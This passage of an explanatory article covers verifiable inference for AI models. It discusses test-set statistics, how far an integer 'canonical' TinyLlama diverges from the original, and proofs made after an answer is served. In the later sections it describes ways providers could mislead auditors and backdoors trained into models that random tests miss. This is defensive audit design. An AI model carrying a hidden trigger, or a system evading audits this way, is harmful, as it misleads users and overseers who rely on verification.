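3. The provider proves how the committed model performs on them.

The provider can no longer fit the model to the test, so ordinary statistics apply. With n test cases, the probability that the error rate in the test differs from the true rate by more than δ is at most

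2e^(−2nδ²)

For 10,000 cases and a δ of 0.02, the probability that the measured error rate differs from the true one by more than δ is at most about 0.07%. Suppose the auditor wants a model that is wrong at most 5% of the time, and passes any model whose error rate in the test is 7% or less. A model that meets the 5% target will almost certainly pass, and one whose true error rate is above 9% will almost certainly fail. Halving δ to 0.01 requires four times as many cases.

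Once a provider has seen the test cases, the auditor can't safely reuse them on the provider's next model. Regular audits therefore need a steady supply of new test cases, which may be harder to produce than the cryptography.

### The integer model and the original

Even an honest provider usually can't prove anything about the exact model it developed, because the proof covers the canonical model, an integer version that may behave differently. For example, Lim and Yong's first canonical version of TinyLlama produced nonsense.

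The fault was in how their software stored the residual stream, the running list of numbers to which each block adds its adjustment. The software used 12 bits per number, which allows only 4,096 different values. If the numbers ranged from −1,000 to 1,000, neighbouring values would be about 0.5 apart, and an adjustment of 0.2 would be lost to rounding. With 24 bits, the values would be about 0.0001 apart.

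Lim and Yong repaired the model by keeping the residual stream at about 24 bits and reducing the precision only around operations that need smaller numbers. To measure the effect, they gave both versions the text the original had written and compared their choices for each next token. Agreement rose from 16% to about 90%. They couldn't use 16 bits everywhere because that exceeded the limits of the proof system's arithmetic. Cutting off the most extreme 0.1% of values at each end reduced agreement to 3%, so the model evidently depends on a few very large numbers.

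Lim and Yong then ran a much larger test, on 334,705 positions in Wikipedia text. The repaired model and the original had the same top token 84.8% or 84.9% of the time, depending on which sample text they had used to set the number ranges. The repaired model was only slightly worse at predicting the actual text. It got the next token right 49.2% of the time, compared with 50.5% for the original, and its perplexity was about 8.5% higher. Many of the disagreements must therefore have been between tokens that were about equally good guesses.

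One changed token alters the context for all later ones, so small differences add up over a reply. In a test, the two versions generated the same eight tokens for only five of 16 short prompts. If a provider served the original TinyLlama and tried to prove its replies with the canonical version, many genuine replies would fail verification.

The provider could avoid this by serving the canonical model and having evaluators test that version, so the original's behaviour would no longer matter. But serving the canonical model could be slow, and even its output wasn't always reproducible. Four of 20 repeat runs with the same input on a graphics card produced different tokens, which Lim and Yong attribute to floating-point steps in the card's software.

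They recommend publishing a fidelity report with each registered model. If the weights and test text are public, an auditor can repeat the measurements. Their results cover one small model and compare it only with a 32-bit version of itself. They haven't measured how closely the canonical Llama-2-70B follows the original.

### Proving an answer after the fact

When a provider makes the proof after sending the answer, as with FlashProve, the proof shows that the committed weights give this answer to this prompt, but not that the provider ran those weights when it served the answer. A provider using Gong and colleagues' method never ran the large network for the customer. Lim and Yong warn that a later proof with the canonical model isn't evidence of an earlier run of the original.

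Often this makes no difference, because a customer who wanted the advertised model's answer has it even if the provider took it from a cache or a small model happened to produce the same words.

Suppose a chatbot gives someone dangerous advice because the provider had added a hidden system prompt that day. In a later dispute, the provider could run the committed model without that prompt, get a harmless answer, and prove that the model produced it. The proof would be valid, but the user never received that answer. To connect the proof to the event, the user needs a signed receipt or a log entry with the hash of the actual reply.

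The timing of a run also matters when its result is used to justify a decision. An agency could reject a grant application for its own reasons and run the model only after the applicant complains, perhaps repeating the run until the score supports the rejection. The design for grant evaluation therefore puts a trusted timestamp on each result, and applicants check that the timestamp predates any dispute. They also check that the hash of the file the model scored matches the hash of the file they submitted.

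An audit of past decisions also requires the original inputs. In *Secure and Confidential Certificates of Online Fairness* (2024), customers give the auditor a commitment to each query so that the company can't alter its records before proving that its decisions were fair.

A provider can strengthen the evidence by committing to the trace when it answers and publishing the Merkle root immediately. This shows that the trace existed by then, but not how much computation went into it, since a provider with a hollow model could fill in most of the trace by copying.

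### Running a bad model correctly

If the advertised model learned a false date for a battle, a proof will confirm that its weights produce that date. If the model refuses loans to one group more often than to another with the same finances, every refusal can come with a valid proof.

Backdoors are harder to find than ordinary mistakes. A backdoor is a hidden rule that someone has trained into a model, such as approving any claim that contains a certain phrase. The rule is part of the weights, so the commitment covers it, and proofs of the answers it affects are still valid. Even a fresh random test would probably miss it. If the phrase appears in one claim in a million, a test of 10,000 claims has only about a 1% chance of including it.

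The commitment is still useful, because other tests of a model mean little unless people know which model they are using. A benchmark score, a fairness audit or a search for backdoors describes one set of weights. If the provider can change the weights unnoticed, the result may not apply to the service.

*Attestable Audits* (2025) builds a system around this idea, in which trusted hardware tests the secret model and users can later confirm that the audited model produced their answers. The hardware also hides the test questions from the provider. *Attestable Audit*, a separate design, includes the test settings in the certificate, so a reader can see how thorough the tests were as well as whether the software passed.

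A fixed identity also helps if someone discovers a fault later. If researchers find a backdoor in a model with a known root, a hospital that stored the root with each answer can find and review the answers that came from that model. Without the root, it would have only a product name, which the provider may have used for several versions.

Every update to a model changes the root, so earlier tests are no longer tied to the model in use. Customers can't tell from the new root whether the provider fixed a small bug or replaced the whole model. A provider that updates its model every month has to have each new version tested, or its customers will be relying on tests of a model they no longer use.
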